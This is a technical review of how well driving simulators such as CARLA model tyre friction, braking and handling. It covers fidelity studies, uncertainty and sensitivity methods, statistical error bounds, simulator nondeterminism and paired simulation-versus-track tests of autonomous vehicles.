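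The standard requires a model that could handle harder cornering. The model must include the fall in sideways force at large slip angles, the interaction of braking and cornering, and any electronic control system that intervenes during the test. CARLA's 0.9 wheel settings provide no way to set that fall in force, and none of its tyre and brake settings represents stability control, so an experimenter would have to add both.

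Passing a test supports using the simulation for variants of the tested car in the same type of manoeuvre. According to the standards, each test covers only a small part of a car's handling. The 2015 draft of ISO 19364 also included a warning that too little was known about how handling relates to avoiding accidents, but the published introduction omits it.

### Simplified models on a race lap

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested how much detail a vehicle model needs when driving software is in control. Their study, *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026), used data from a full-size driverless race car that reached 267 km/h and a lateral acceleration of about 15 m/s² at Monza in June 2023. They had presented the study at a conference in June 2024.

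The detailed vehicle model had separate suspension at each wheel, Magic Formula tyres, aerodynamic forces and delays in the steering and powertrain. Simpler versions were made by removing one kind of detail at a time. The same control software drove every version along the planned path from the real lap. Each version did this 30 times because timing differences between programs made the results vary slightly. With further runs at other speeds, there were more than 550 runs in total.

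Sagmeister and colleagues mainly measured how far the car strayed sideways from its planned path. They compared the simulated car's largest error with the real car's, then calculated a mismatch score for the whole lap. The score averages the squared difference between the simulated and real errors, giving more weight to places where the real error was large. A simulation therefore scores poorly if its largest error is the right size but occurs in the wrong corner.

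| Vehicle model | Average gap to the real car's largest error (m) | Mismatch over the lap (detailed model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | about 0.1 | 1 |
| No load transfer | about 0.2 | about 0.9 |
| Magic Formula with only four parameters per direction | 0.3–0.4 | over 1.75 |
| Bicycle model (also without load transfer) | 0.3–0.4 | over 1.75 |
| Linear tyres, whose force never levels off | 0.3–0.4 | about 3 |

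Simplifying the tyres reduced accuracy more than removing load transfer did. The gaps of 0.3 to 0.4 m are more than 40% of the real car's largest error. Nearly all the models, including the detailed one, also tended to predict smaller errors than the real car made. Underestimating these errors is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the car appear to need less room than it does. Sagmeister and colleagues suggest that wind or dirt on the track, which no model included, may explain part of the difference.

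They then repeated the lap at different speeds. Lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so driving 10% faster raises it by 21%. They had no real data for these laps, so they compared each simplified model with the detailed one. For most simplifications, the difference grew steeply as the car approached its limit. Leaving out the actuator delays had a roughly constant effect until very close to the limit, so these delays matter in gentle driving too.

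The study gives no percentage of the handling limit at which a simplification becomes unacceptable. It reports acceleration in m/s², and the recorded lap required up to 14.4 m/s². A single percentage would be hard to define for this car because aerodynamic downforce raises its cornering limit as it speeds up.

Near the limit, a 10% reduction in tyre grip and stiffness had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification, but in gentle driving it had less effect than any of them. An engineer with limited time should therefore measure the tyres and the road before modelling the suspension geometry, at least for tests of hard manoeuvres. Computing time is a weak reason for choosing a simple model, since the detailed one needed about 0.1 ms of processor time for each 0.8 ms step.

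The comparison somewhat favours the detailed model. The Munich team had no data for its tyres, so it started with values for a high-performance road tyre and adjusted them until the simulated lap resembled the recorded one. The table compares the models with that same lap, so the detailed model's close match is a result of calibration rather than validation. The team derived the simplified models from the detailed one without refitting them. A bicycle model fitted directly to the lap might have done better, but it still could not represent different loads on the left and right tyres.

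The car was also very stiff, and its controller can tolerate errors in its vehicle model. Sagmeister and colleagues expect similar trends for other vehicles and suggest that a less robust controller could increase the differences. I would be more cautious about applying the exact ranking to a road car, because its softer suspension allows more roll.

### Pass and fail as a manoeuvre uses more grip

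*DynLimit* shows how quickly a safety verdict can change near the limit. Xiao and colleagues define the demand of a manoeuvre as the share of available grip that its planned path and speed require:

D = √(a<sub>x</sub>² + a<sub>y</sub>²)/(µg)

Here a<sub>x</sub> is the planned braking or forward acceleration at a given moment, a<sub>y</sub> is the planned lateral acceleration, and D is the maximum over the manoeuvre. A plan that calls for cornering at 6 m/s² while braking at 3 m/s² has a demand of 0.76 at a µ of 0.9 and 1.14 at a µ of 0.6.

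The benchmark has eight task families, each with five levels of difficulty and three friction settings. Three control methods drove every combination, making 360 runs, and another 90 runs were used to check particular results more closely. In six families, the road had a µ of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 throughout. The table shows how many runs passed in five of these six, out of nine at each level (three methods on three surfaces).

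| Task | D = 0.5 | D = 0.7 | D = 0.9 | D = 1.1 | D = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight braking | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking and steering around an obstacle | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Slalom | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double lane change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the nine runs left the road at 90% of the available grip, although a test at 50% would suggest that all three methods handle curves safely. In extra runs at a µ of 0.6, Pure Pursuit passed the curve at 85% of the available grip and failed at 90%. A 6% error in µ is enough to move a run from one level to the other.

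Some cars passed at demands above 1, which is possible because the demand applies to the planned path, and a car can complete the task on a gentler path or at a lower speed. A failure at low demand does not prove that the tyres ran out of grip. For example, one planner completed no slalom or double lane change at any level, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to how it follows tasks.

In the braking runs, every method passed at a µ of 0.6 and a demand of 0.9, which requires 5.3 m/s², but failed at a µ of 0.9 and a demand of 0.7, which requires 6.2 m/s². The tyres had more grip to spare in the failed runs, and all three methods shared one speed controller, so the controller or the brakes probably set the limit.

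Whether a run passes can also depend on a tiny distance. In the curve at a demand of 0.9, Pure Pursuit failed because a corner of the car crossed the road edge by 0.09 mm. Another method passed with 1.57 m to spare, even though its car slid at a larger angle. Experimenters should report the margin as well as the pass or fail result.

Testing should also continue after the first failure. In braking tests with different grip under the left and right wheels, two methods passed when the difference was moderate, failed when it was larger because the vehicle left the road, and passed again when it was larger still.

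Xiao and colleagues deliberately left their vehicle model uncalibrated. They did not compare it with a physical vehicle or with CarSim, although they describe a connection to CarSim. The table therefore shows how verdicts can change near the tyre limit, but its thresholds do not apply to any real car.

### Replacing CARLA's vehicle model

When CARLA's tyres and suspension are too simple for a test, the experimenter can calculate the car's motion in another program and keep CARLA for the scene and sensors. Options include CarSim, the open-source physics engine Chrono and a bicycle model fitted to the car. The more detailed options need much more data.

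| Replacement | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted bicycle model | Mass, axle positions, yaw inertia, front and rear tyre curves, steering delay | Cannot represent different grip or load on the left and right |
| Four-wheel model with load transfer | Also track width, centre-of-mass height and roll stiffness | Leaves out changes in wheel angle as the suspension moves |
| Detailed CarSim or Chrono model | Also suspension measurements, springs, dampers, steering, brakes and powertrain | Many values to measure, and a guessed value can hide among them |

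Even a well-equipped team may lack some of this data. The Munich researchers had the race car's set-up data but neither its tyre data nor its exact suspension geometry. *Autonomy Oriented Digital Twins for Real2Sim2Real Autoware Deployment* (Samak and Samak, 2023) models a full-size car's powertrain using an engine torque curve, gear ratios and a map of when the gearbox shifts. The full-size car ran only in simulation, and the physical runs used vehicles at one-tenth and one-fourteenth scale.

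The replacement itself takes five steps:

1. Switch off CARLA's physics for the test car.
2. Send the driving software's steering, throttle and brake commands to the new model.
3. Calculate the motion in steps short enough for the tyres, then return the car's position and orientation to CARLA.
4. Rebuild any sensor or collision function that relied on CARLA's physics.
5. Repeat the braking and handling tests, and compare them with measurements that played no part in fitting the model.

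After the switch, CARLA's `tire_friction` and friction triggers no longer affect the car. The new model needs its own description of the road, including slopes and slippery patches. The Munich team wrote a separate module to add the forces from Monza's slopes and banking, because its vehicle model assumed a flat road. If the new model's description of the road differs from CARLA's, the camera images might show a wet road while the model calculates tyre forces for a dry one.

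### R-CARLA and its 42% improvement

Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *R-CARLA*, used this approach for autonomous racing. They replaced CARLA's physics with a bicycle model with Magic Formula tyres. They used the same driving software to drive a half-scale gokart around a real track and a virtual copy of it. For each lap they recorded the time and the largest and average distances from the planned path. The table shows how far the simulated values were from the real ones.

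| Gap between simulation and real gokart | CARLA's physics | Replacement model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (s) | 5.48 | 1.03 | 81% |
| Largest lateral error (m) | 1.12 | 0.73 | 34% |
| Average lateral error (m) | 0.206 | 0.184 | 11% |

The paper's headline figure, a 42% smaller reality gap for vehicle dynamics, is the average of an 81% reduction for lap time and reductions of 34% and 11% for the two lateral errors. Lap time accounts for almost two thirds of the figure. The lateral errors better measure whether a car stays on its path, and their average reduction is about 23%.

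The lateral improvement is also hard to credit to the vehicle model alone. In another simulated run, the software received the gokart's exact position instead of estimating it from sensors. The lap-time gap shrank to 0.459 s, but the gap in the largest lateral error grew to 1.171 m and the gap in the average to 0.544 m, both worse than with CARLA's physics. The close match in the main test therefore depended on position errors in the simulation resembling those on the real gokart. Brunner and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between laps, so the drop from 0.206 to 0.184 m could be ordinary variation.

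A gokart test provides little evidence about how a road car handles. Karts are light and low, and they usually have no suspension, so they hardly show the roll and load transfer that affect a road car in a swerve. They also lack anti-lock brakes and stability control. CARLA's physics suits urban vehicles, so it was a weak baseline for this test. The 42% figure excludes the study's second vehicle, a tenth-scale car, because it was too small for CARLA's physics to simulate.

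The published equations apply the requested acceleration directly to the car's forward motion, so the tyres limit cornering but not braking. This simplification matters for anyone who reuses the method in a safety test, because a car on a simulated icy road could brake at 8 m/s² while sliding sideways.

The other simplification affects the simulated motion sensor, which Brunner and colleagues rewrote because CARLA's version relied on the physics they had switched off. Their formula calculates lateral acceleration only from changes in the car's sideways speed. In a steady bend that speed is constant, so the formula gives zero, whereas a real sensor would measure v²/R. Software that uses this signal to detect a slide would get wrong readings even with a perfect tyre model.

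### Two studies of full-size cars

In his bachelor's thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, *Simulation of Automated Cayenne Porsche in the CARLA Simulator*, Matějček (2023) compared CARLA 0.9.13 with a real Porsche Cayenne. Automated parking software had already driven the car along a simple and a more complex parking path, and he ran the same software on the same paths in CARLA.

The simulated car followed paths of the same length and changed direction at the right points. It reacted to acceleration and braking commands sooner than the real car but turned more slowly than the software requested. Matějček compared the two cars by plotting their position, heading, speed and acceleration, but he did not calculate an error or set a tolerance. He concluded that the simulation is suitable for testing whether the parking software works and listed better physical parameters as future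 work.

That conclusion is fair for parking. A car driving at 5 km/h around a circle of 6 m radius needs only 0.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so almost any tyre setting would provide enough grip. The quicker reaction to braking would matter much more at road speed.

The delay might come from the control software rather than the brake settings. The parking software requested an acceleration, which a translation program turned into a target speed. Another controller then chose the throttle and brake, using gains that Matějček had found by experiment. Any of these steps could have changed the delay, so an engineer would need to log the signals between them before adjusting CARLA's brakes.

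*Autonomous Hi-Speed Racecar Simulation* (Tiwari, 2024), from Purdue University, compared two simulators of a full-size driverless race car, neither of them CARLA. In each, the car drove on a flat surface with its front wheels at 1°, at speeds from 15 to 70 m/s. The car understeered throughout in one simulator but oversteered at high speed in the other. Tiwari then changed aerodynamic and tyre values in one simulator and the rear differential in the other. After these changes, the car understeered at every speed in both simulators, with almost the same cornering stiffness.

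This agreement is useful for finding inconsistent settings, but both simulators could still be wrong about the car. For example, one simulator originally had a spool, which forces both rear wheels to turn at the same speed, while the other used a bicycle model, which merges the rear wheels and so cannot represent a differential. Replacing the spool with a limited-slip differential, which lets the wheels turn at different speeds, brought the results closer together. But the Munich team's car, from the same racing competition a year earlier, had a spool. If Purdue's car had one too, the change brought the simulators closer together by making one of them less like the real car.

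Tiwari writes that the new values came from data on the actual car and that the results closely match it, but the study includes no measured response to compare with the simulated curves. He leaves that comparison to future tests with an instrumented race car.

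## Carrying uncertain friction and brake values into the safety result

A simulated test with a single friction coefficient (µ) describes one car on one road surface. A real car drives on dry, wet and icy roads, its tyres wear, its load changes, and its brakes can be hot or worn. The driving software often cannot detect these conditions until it brakes. An experimenter who has tuned the simulated car to one measured stop still has to find out how the safety result changes as these conditions vary.

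Low friction can also break safety arguments that don't involve stopping distance. In *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023) analysed a controller that locks a car's doors while its wheels are turning. The design assumes that a moving car's wheels are always turning. In CARLA, they found that this assumption fails when the road's friction coefficient drops from 1.0 to 0.5 or less and the car skids. By the controller's logic, the doors would then unlock while the car is moving. The 0.5 figure doesn't apply generally, because whether a wheel locks also depends on brake torque. With CARLA's generic brake torque of 1,500 Nm, a wheel with a radius of 0.33 m and a load of 4,415 N locks under full braking at any friction coefficient below about 1.03.

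### An obstacle 25 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 25 m ahead. The brakes act after 0.5 s, and the car then slows as hard as its grip allows.

| µ | Stopping distance (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.9 | Stops 7.1 m short |
| 0.7 | 21.0 | Stops 4.0 m short |
| 0.4 | 31.5 | Hits the obstacle at 26 km/h |
| 0.1 | 105 | Hits the obstacle at 45 km/h |

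The car covers 6.9 m during the delay, which leaves 18.1 m for braking. It stops in time only if µ is at least v²/(2g × 18.1 m), or about 0.54. To turn this into a collision rate, the experimenter has to assume how often each value of µ occurs.

| Assumed distribution of µ | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% |
| 90% dry (0.8 to 1.0), 9% wet (0.4 to 0.8), 1% ice (0.1) | 4% |
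| Evenly spread from 0.5 to 0.9 | 11% |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.9 | 41% |

The car, software and obstacle are the same in every row, so readers can learn very little from a collision rate over "randomised friction" if the paper doesn't give the distribution. The threshold of 0.54 is more useful because it does not depend on the distribution, and anyone who has measured friction on their own roads can calculate a collision rate from it.

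### Finding the values that matter

The ranges for friction and brake values should come from measurements of the car and roads in the safety claim. For a dry road, the trailer measurements from the NHTSA tests would justify a narrow friction range around 0.9. A claim about winter driving needs a much wider range. The experimenter should also measure the brake delay and the effect of load.

With many uncertain values, testing every combination takes too long. Sensitivity analysis identifies the values that change the result most. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compare the main methods in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*. The table applies the paper's run counts to a car with eight uncertain values.

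| Method | What the experimenter does | Simulation runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Changes each value slightly from one starting point | 9 to 16 | Describes only the area around that point |
| One at a time | Moves each value across its range while the others stay fixed | 80, with ten settings per value | Misses interactions |
| Morris | Changes single values from many random starting points | 180, with 20 starting points | Ranks the values without measuring interactions precisely |
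| Sobol | Divides the variation in the result among the values and their combinations | About 10,000, with 1,000 samples | Requires independent values |

In the obstacle example, a local analysis can mislead because the effect of changing µ depends on its starting value. Lowering µ by 0.01 adds 0.12 m to the stopping distance near a µ of 0.9, but 0.6 m near 0.4. An extra 0.01 s of delay adds 0.14 m at any µ, so an experimenter who starts from a dry road could conclude that µ matters less than the delay.

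The effect of brake torque on stopping distance depends on friction, and some methods can miss this interaction. Suppose an 1,800 kg car loses 40% of CARLA's generic total torque of 6,000 Nm. If load transfer is ignored, the loss adds 5 m to the stop at a µ of 0.9, because the brakes rather than the tyres now limit the deceleration, but adds nothing at a µ of 0.4. An experimenter who varies torque only on a slippery road would therefore wrongly drop torque from the study. The Morris method would probably catch this, because the effect of torque would differ widely between starting points.

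For any of these methods, closest distance or impact speed is a better output than a simple pass or fail.

The experimenter should then sample the important values jointly, so that they occur together in the simulation as they do on the road. Suppose half of all stops happen on a dry road, with a µ of 0.9 and a delay of 0.3 s. The other half happen in rain, with a µ of 0.6 and a delay of 0.8 s because the software detects obstacles later. The car hits the obstacle only when µ is low and the delay is long, which is true of every rainy stop, so the collision rate is 50%. If the experimenter samples µ and delay independently, that combination occurs in only a quarter of runs, and the rate falls to 25%. Sobol's method normally assumes independent inputs, so it suits tyres poorly, because µ and cornering stiffness are correlated.

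### Locating the change from pass to fail

In a full driving test there is no formula for the threshold, so the experimenter has to find it from runs. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, did this for seven driving programs in CARLA. Each of their sets of scenes varies one measured quantity, such as the gap between two parked cars. They fitted a curve to the share of runs that passed:

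P(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(x − x*)</sup>)

Here x is the measured quantity, x* is the value at which half the runs pass, and β sets how sharply the result changes. Resampling the runs at each value gives an interval for x*. For the driving program TFv6, tested at twelve widths with three runs each, half the runs passed without contact at a gap of 2.84 m (interval 2.59 to 3.14 m).

Bulat and colleagues did not vary friction, but the same curve works with µ on the horizontal axis. A safety claim needs a stricter threshold than a 50% failure rate. If x* were 0.54 and β were 40, the failure rate would fall to 1% only at a µ of about 0.66. Three runs per value are far too few to confirm a rate that low. The curve also assumes that more grip always lowers the failure rate, so the experimenter should first sweep the whole range and look for reversals like those in *DynLimit*.

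For oncoming traffic, Bulat and colleagues used the gaps they measured in each run instead of the gaps they had requested, because congestion stretched some gaps. Friction can be treated the same way by plotting results against the deceleration the simulated car achieves, since `tire_friction` may not equal µ.

CARLA's usual driving score can be higher for a car that crashes than for one that stops. In the same study, when gaps were too narrow to pass, one program that always drove on and hit the parked cars averaged 52.2 points, while programs that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A friction study that reports only this score could therefore make a car that slides into an obstacle look better than one that stops.

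### Natural variation and unknown fixed values

Road friction varies from one stop to the next, and more research will not remove that variation. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. The greatest deceleration a particular car's brakes can produce may be nearly fixed but unknown to the experimenter. This is epistemic uncertainty, which a measurement can reduce.

Treating a fixed but unknown brake limit as if it varied between stops, as friction does, produces a misleading collision rate. In the obstacle example, the car must decelerate at 5.34 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. Suppose µ varies evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 between stops, and the car's brake limit is known only to lie between 5 and 9 m/s². If the limit is below 5.34 m/s², the car hits the obstacle every time. If the limit is higher, the car hits the obstacle in 11% of stops, because µ is too low. Drawing both values at random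 gives a collision rate of 19%, although any given car's rate is either 11% or 100%.

The experimenter can avoid this with two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a possible value for the unknown brake limit, and the inner loop runs many stops with varying µ. This gives a collision rate for each brake limit, in this case 11% and 100%. The next step is to find out which limit applies, and a few hard stops on a dry track would probably be enough.

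### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is a training method in which the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and brake strength before each run. A controller trained this way cannot rely on one simulated car's exact behaviour, so it tends to learn commands that work across the range of values. Experimenters can also test a finished controller with values drawn the same way.

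Varying the friction and brake values is a sensible way to make a controller less fragile, but a high pass rate across simulated values does not validate the simulator. The range may exclude the real values, as when friction varies from 0.6 to 0.9 for a car that will drive on ice. The simulator's equations may also omit a physical effect, and varying the existing parameters may not make up for it.

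Suppose a real car has a µ of 0.8 and brakes that take 0.3 s to act, while the simulator has no delay. An experimenter varies the simulated µ from 0.6 to 0.8, a range that includes the true value. From 20 km/h, the real car needs 3.6 m to stop, but the simulated car needs at most 2.6 m. To match the real stopping distance, the simulated µ would have to be 0.43 from 20 km/h and 0.68 from 100 km/h, so no single value of µ corrects for the missing delay.

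Running the same test in a second simulator can catch some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises test results that agree across two simulators. However, if neither simulator models brake delay, both will give the same wrong stopping distance.

### Bounding the error with physical runs

Another approach measures how wrong the simulator is and adds that error to the simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, put a real robot in a random state, gave it a random command and recorded its state a moment later. They calculated the same movement with a simple model and measured the difference. After N trials, they kept the largest difference:

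Λ<sub>N</sub> = max ‖x<sub>real</sub> − x<sub>sim</sub>‖

With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, a new trial's error will be no larger than Λ<sub>N</sub> with probability at least 1 − ε. The reasoning is short. If larger errors made up more than a fraction ε of all trials, the chance of missing them N times in a row would be less than (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. The formula gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence:

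| Share of new trials the bound must cover | Physical trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |

Akella and colleagues carried the bound into the safety result by adding a random error of up to Λ<sub>N</sub> at every simulated step. They then looked for a controller that stayed safe in this harsher simulation. By the same formula, 300 successful runs give 95% confidence that the controller's success rate in that simulation is at least 99%.

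They tried this on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. A bound covering 99.5% of errors required 600 physical trials on the wheeled robots, and one covering 97% required 100 on the four-legged robot. The chosen controllers then steered the real robots around obstacles without further tuning, succeeding in all 40 wheeled runs and all 10 four-legged runs.

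These results are encouraging, but the hardware runs alone are weak evidence of a very low failure rate. At 95% confidence, forty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. The robots also moved at no more than about 0.2 m/s, so the experiment provides little evidence about a car near its tyre limit.

The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that new situations come from the same distribution. It also applies to only one step at a time. If errors were independent, a bound that holds with 99.5% probability at each step would hold throughout a 200-step run only 37% of the time. The other runs would not necessarily crash, but the 99% success rate in simulation does not automatically apply to the hardware.

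Random errors in simulated speed also partly cancel during a stop, but overestimating the brakes causes an error in the same direction at every step. For example, a car might be predicted to brake from 50 km/h at 8 m/s², with a possible speed error of up to 0.1 m/s in each 0.1 s step. If the errors are random, the braking distance typically changes by about a quarter of a metre. If the real car loses 0.1 m/s less speed than predicted at every step, it needs another 1.7 m to stop. A braking test should therefore include a constant error in the direction that lengthens the stop.

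A single bound can also be too cautious in gentle driving, because one large error near the tyre limit sets Λ<sub>N</sub> for every situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the bound depend on the machine's state and command. They also account for randomness in the simulator. When they ran a simulated robot 1,000 times from the same position, using an earlier controller that ignored this randomness, it collided in 44 runs. Their bound limits only the average error between a simple model and a detailed simulator, so physical data is still needed to support a claim about a real machine.

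### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the general formula and uses it to decide when a robot should abandon an action that might spill a bottle. The experimenter sorts n measured errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

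where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − α.

To apply this to braking, an engineer could make 19 stops with a real car and simulate each of them. For a 95% bound, k is 19, so the bound is the largest of the 19 errors. Suppose the real car stopped at most 1.8 m farther on than the simulated one. In the obstacle example, the engineer would add 1.8 m to every simulated stopping distance. The car would still pass at a µ of 0.7, stopping in 22.8 m, but the lowest µ at which it passes would rise from 0.54 to 0.60.

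Conformal prediction needs only 19 stops here, while the method used by Akella and colleagues needs 59 for the same 95%, because the conformal probability is an average over all the sets of 19 stops the engineer might have made. The bound from an unlucky set covers less, and there is about a 14% chance that it covers fewer than 90% of future stops.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new stop is statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. Stops on a dry track in July are not exchangeable with stops on a January drive. Even with the right mix of surfaces, the guarantee only holds on average across all stops. If 90% of stops are on dry roads, where the bound always holds, and the rest are on wet roads, the bound can fail in half of the wet stops and still cover 95% overall.

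In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) predict how far a vehicle with degraded or failed actuators will stray sideways from its planned path. Their prediction bounds are meant to contain the actual deviation equally often in each group of conditions. A braking study could do the same with separate bounds for dry, wet and icy roads, but it would need measured stops on each surface.

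If the real conditions differ from the calibration data, the engineer can enlarge the bound. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses this approach to predict which states a machine can reach when its behaviour differs from the simulator's. As *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the method assumes how large the difference is. Someone still has to justify that assumption, which for an untested road surface probably requires measurements on that surface.

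### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

A simulator can help to estimate a real average even if its values are wrong, as long as its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, measure a quantity F in real drives and its simulated counterpart G in simulations of the same drives. They then run many more simulations and correct the real average:

estimate = average F + β(average G in the extra runs − average G in the paired runs)

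The factor β depends on how closely F and G vary together. If the extra simulations contain more close encounters than the paired ones, the formula lowers the estimate of the real distance to other vehicles.

At intersections, the simulated and real closest distances had a correlation of 0.995. Luo and colleagues used 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations to estimate the average closest distance as precisely as they could have with 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations hardly improved the estimate.

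The method estimates an average, which may not capture rare dangerous cases, as acknowledged in the paper. A car can keep a comfortable average distance and still hit something once in every thousand drives. The driving simulator also reconstructed recorded scenes, so the high correlation provides no evidence about CARLA's tyres or brakes.

### When the same run gives different results

A simulator can produce different results even when the experimenter changes nothing. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran six scenes 1,000 times each in CARLA 0.9.6, with a fixed time step and synchronous mode. The table shows the largest standard deviation in any road user's position for the four scenes with vehicles. The right-hand column excludes everything after a collision and all runs that used more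 than 75% of the computer's capacity.

| Scene | All runs (cm) | Restricted runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 | 0.7 |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 | 0.98 |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 | 0.05 |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 59 | Less than 0.001 |

Most of these differences are too small to change the result of a stop with 4 m to spare, but they could change the result of a test in which a car misses an obstacle by a few centimetres. A small set of runs can also miss rare deviations. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than about 10 cm. An experimenter who made 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

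The problem still appears in published experiments with later versions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass once and fail the next time. Bulat and colleagues repeated one scene five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision. Experimenters should therefore check CARLA's deterministic mode on their own set-up and be wary of anything that happens after the first collision.

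The driving software can also make results differ between runs. Sagmeister and colleagues traced the variation in their race-car runs to timing differences between programs and to the solver in the motion controller. This variation comes from the computer and does not represent changes in the road or brakes.

### What a paper should report

Readers need enough detail to rebuild the simulated car and judge whether it resembles the real one. A settings file is better than a description, because a phrase such as "tuned to match" leaves out the values that matter.

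| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Software | CARLA version, physics engine, map, driving-software version and control interface |
| Vehicle | Model name and all physics values, read back from the car after it appears |
| Road | Friction of the road material and any friction triggers |
| Origin of values | Whether each one is a default, copied, measured or tuned, and the data behind it |
| Resulting behaviour | Delay, peak and mean deceleration, and stopping distance from at least two speeds |
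| Uncertainty | Range and distribution of each varied value, which values vary together, and which are fixed but unknown |
| Timing | Synchronous or asynchronous mode, time step, substeps and any added brake delay |
| Repetition | Seeds, number of identical runs, spread of results, computer hardware and load |
| Outcomes | Closest distance and impact speed at each tested value, with the pass/fail boundary and its interval |
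| Excluded runs | How many, and why |
| Physical runs | Number, surface, tyres, load and speeds, and which runs served for calibration |

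## Whether simulated safety results recur on physical vehicles

A simulated safety result may not recur on the real car, even if the experimenter measures the car's brakes, varies friction over a realistic range and publishes every setting. To find out whether it does, the experimenter needs a paired test, which runs the same driving software through the same scenario in simulation and on a physical vehicle and applies the same pass criterion to both runs.

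The criterion should cover the outcome, such as a collision or the smallest distance to a pedestrian, as well as the car's path. If the simulated car stops 6 m from a pedestrian and the real one stops 4 m away, their stopping points differ by 2 m but both runs pass. If the simulated car stops 0.2 m away and the real one overshoots the pedestrian's position by 0.1 m, their stopping points differ by only 0.3 m, but the real car hits the pedestrian.

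### Four combinations of verdicts

Each paired test has one of four results. The numbers in this table are invented, for a team that runs 1,000 scenarios both ways.

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 40 (recurring failures) | 10 (false alarms) |
| Simulated car passes | 60 (missed failures) | 890 (recurring passes) |

Physical tests are expensive, so a team that simulates 1,000 scenarios and finds 50 failures may test only those 50 on the track. If 40 recur, the team might report 80% agreement. But if the real car would also fail in 60 of the 950 scenarios that passed in simulation, the team would not learn that the simulator missed 60 of the car's 100 failures. To estimate how many failures the simulator missed, the team also has to drive a random sample of the scenarios that passed.

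The overall agreement of 93% is also misleading. The real car passes 90% of the scenarios, so a simulator that passed every scenario would agree with it 90% of the time without finding any failures. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four counts and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass/fail boundary.

### Pedestrian tests at GoMentum

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* is an early example with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving program Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed at 1 m/s, hesitated partway and walked on. At GoMentum, a test site in California, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The simulated tests ran in LGSVL, another open-source simulator, on a scanned 3D model of the same streets.

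The researchers randomly varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which leaves 0.4 m in front of the bumper. Only 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

The track tests used seven cases, chosen mostly from the middle of clusters with similar results so that small staging errors would be less likely to change the outcome. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two were clearly safe (S1 and S2).

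| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

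The unsafe verdict recurred in 5 of 8 runs (63%) and the safe verdict in 14 of 15 (93%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 24% to 91% for unsafe verdicts and from 68% to nearly 100% for safe ones.

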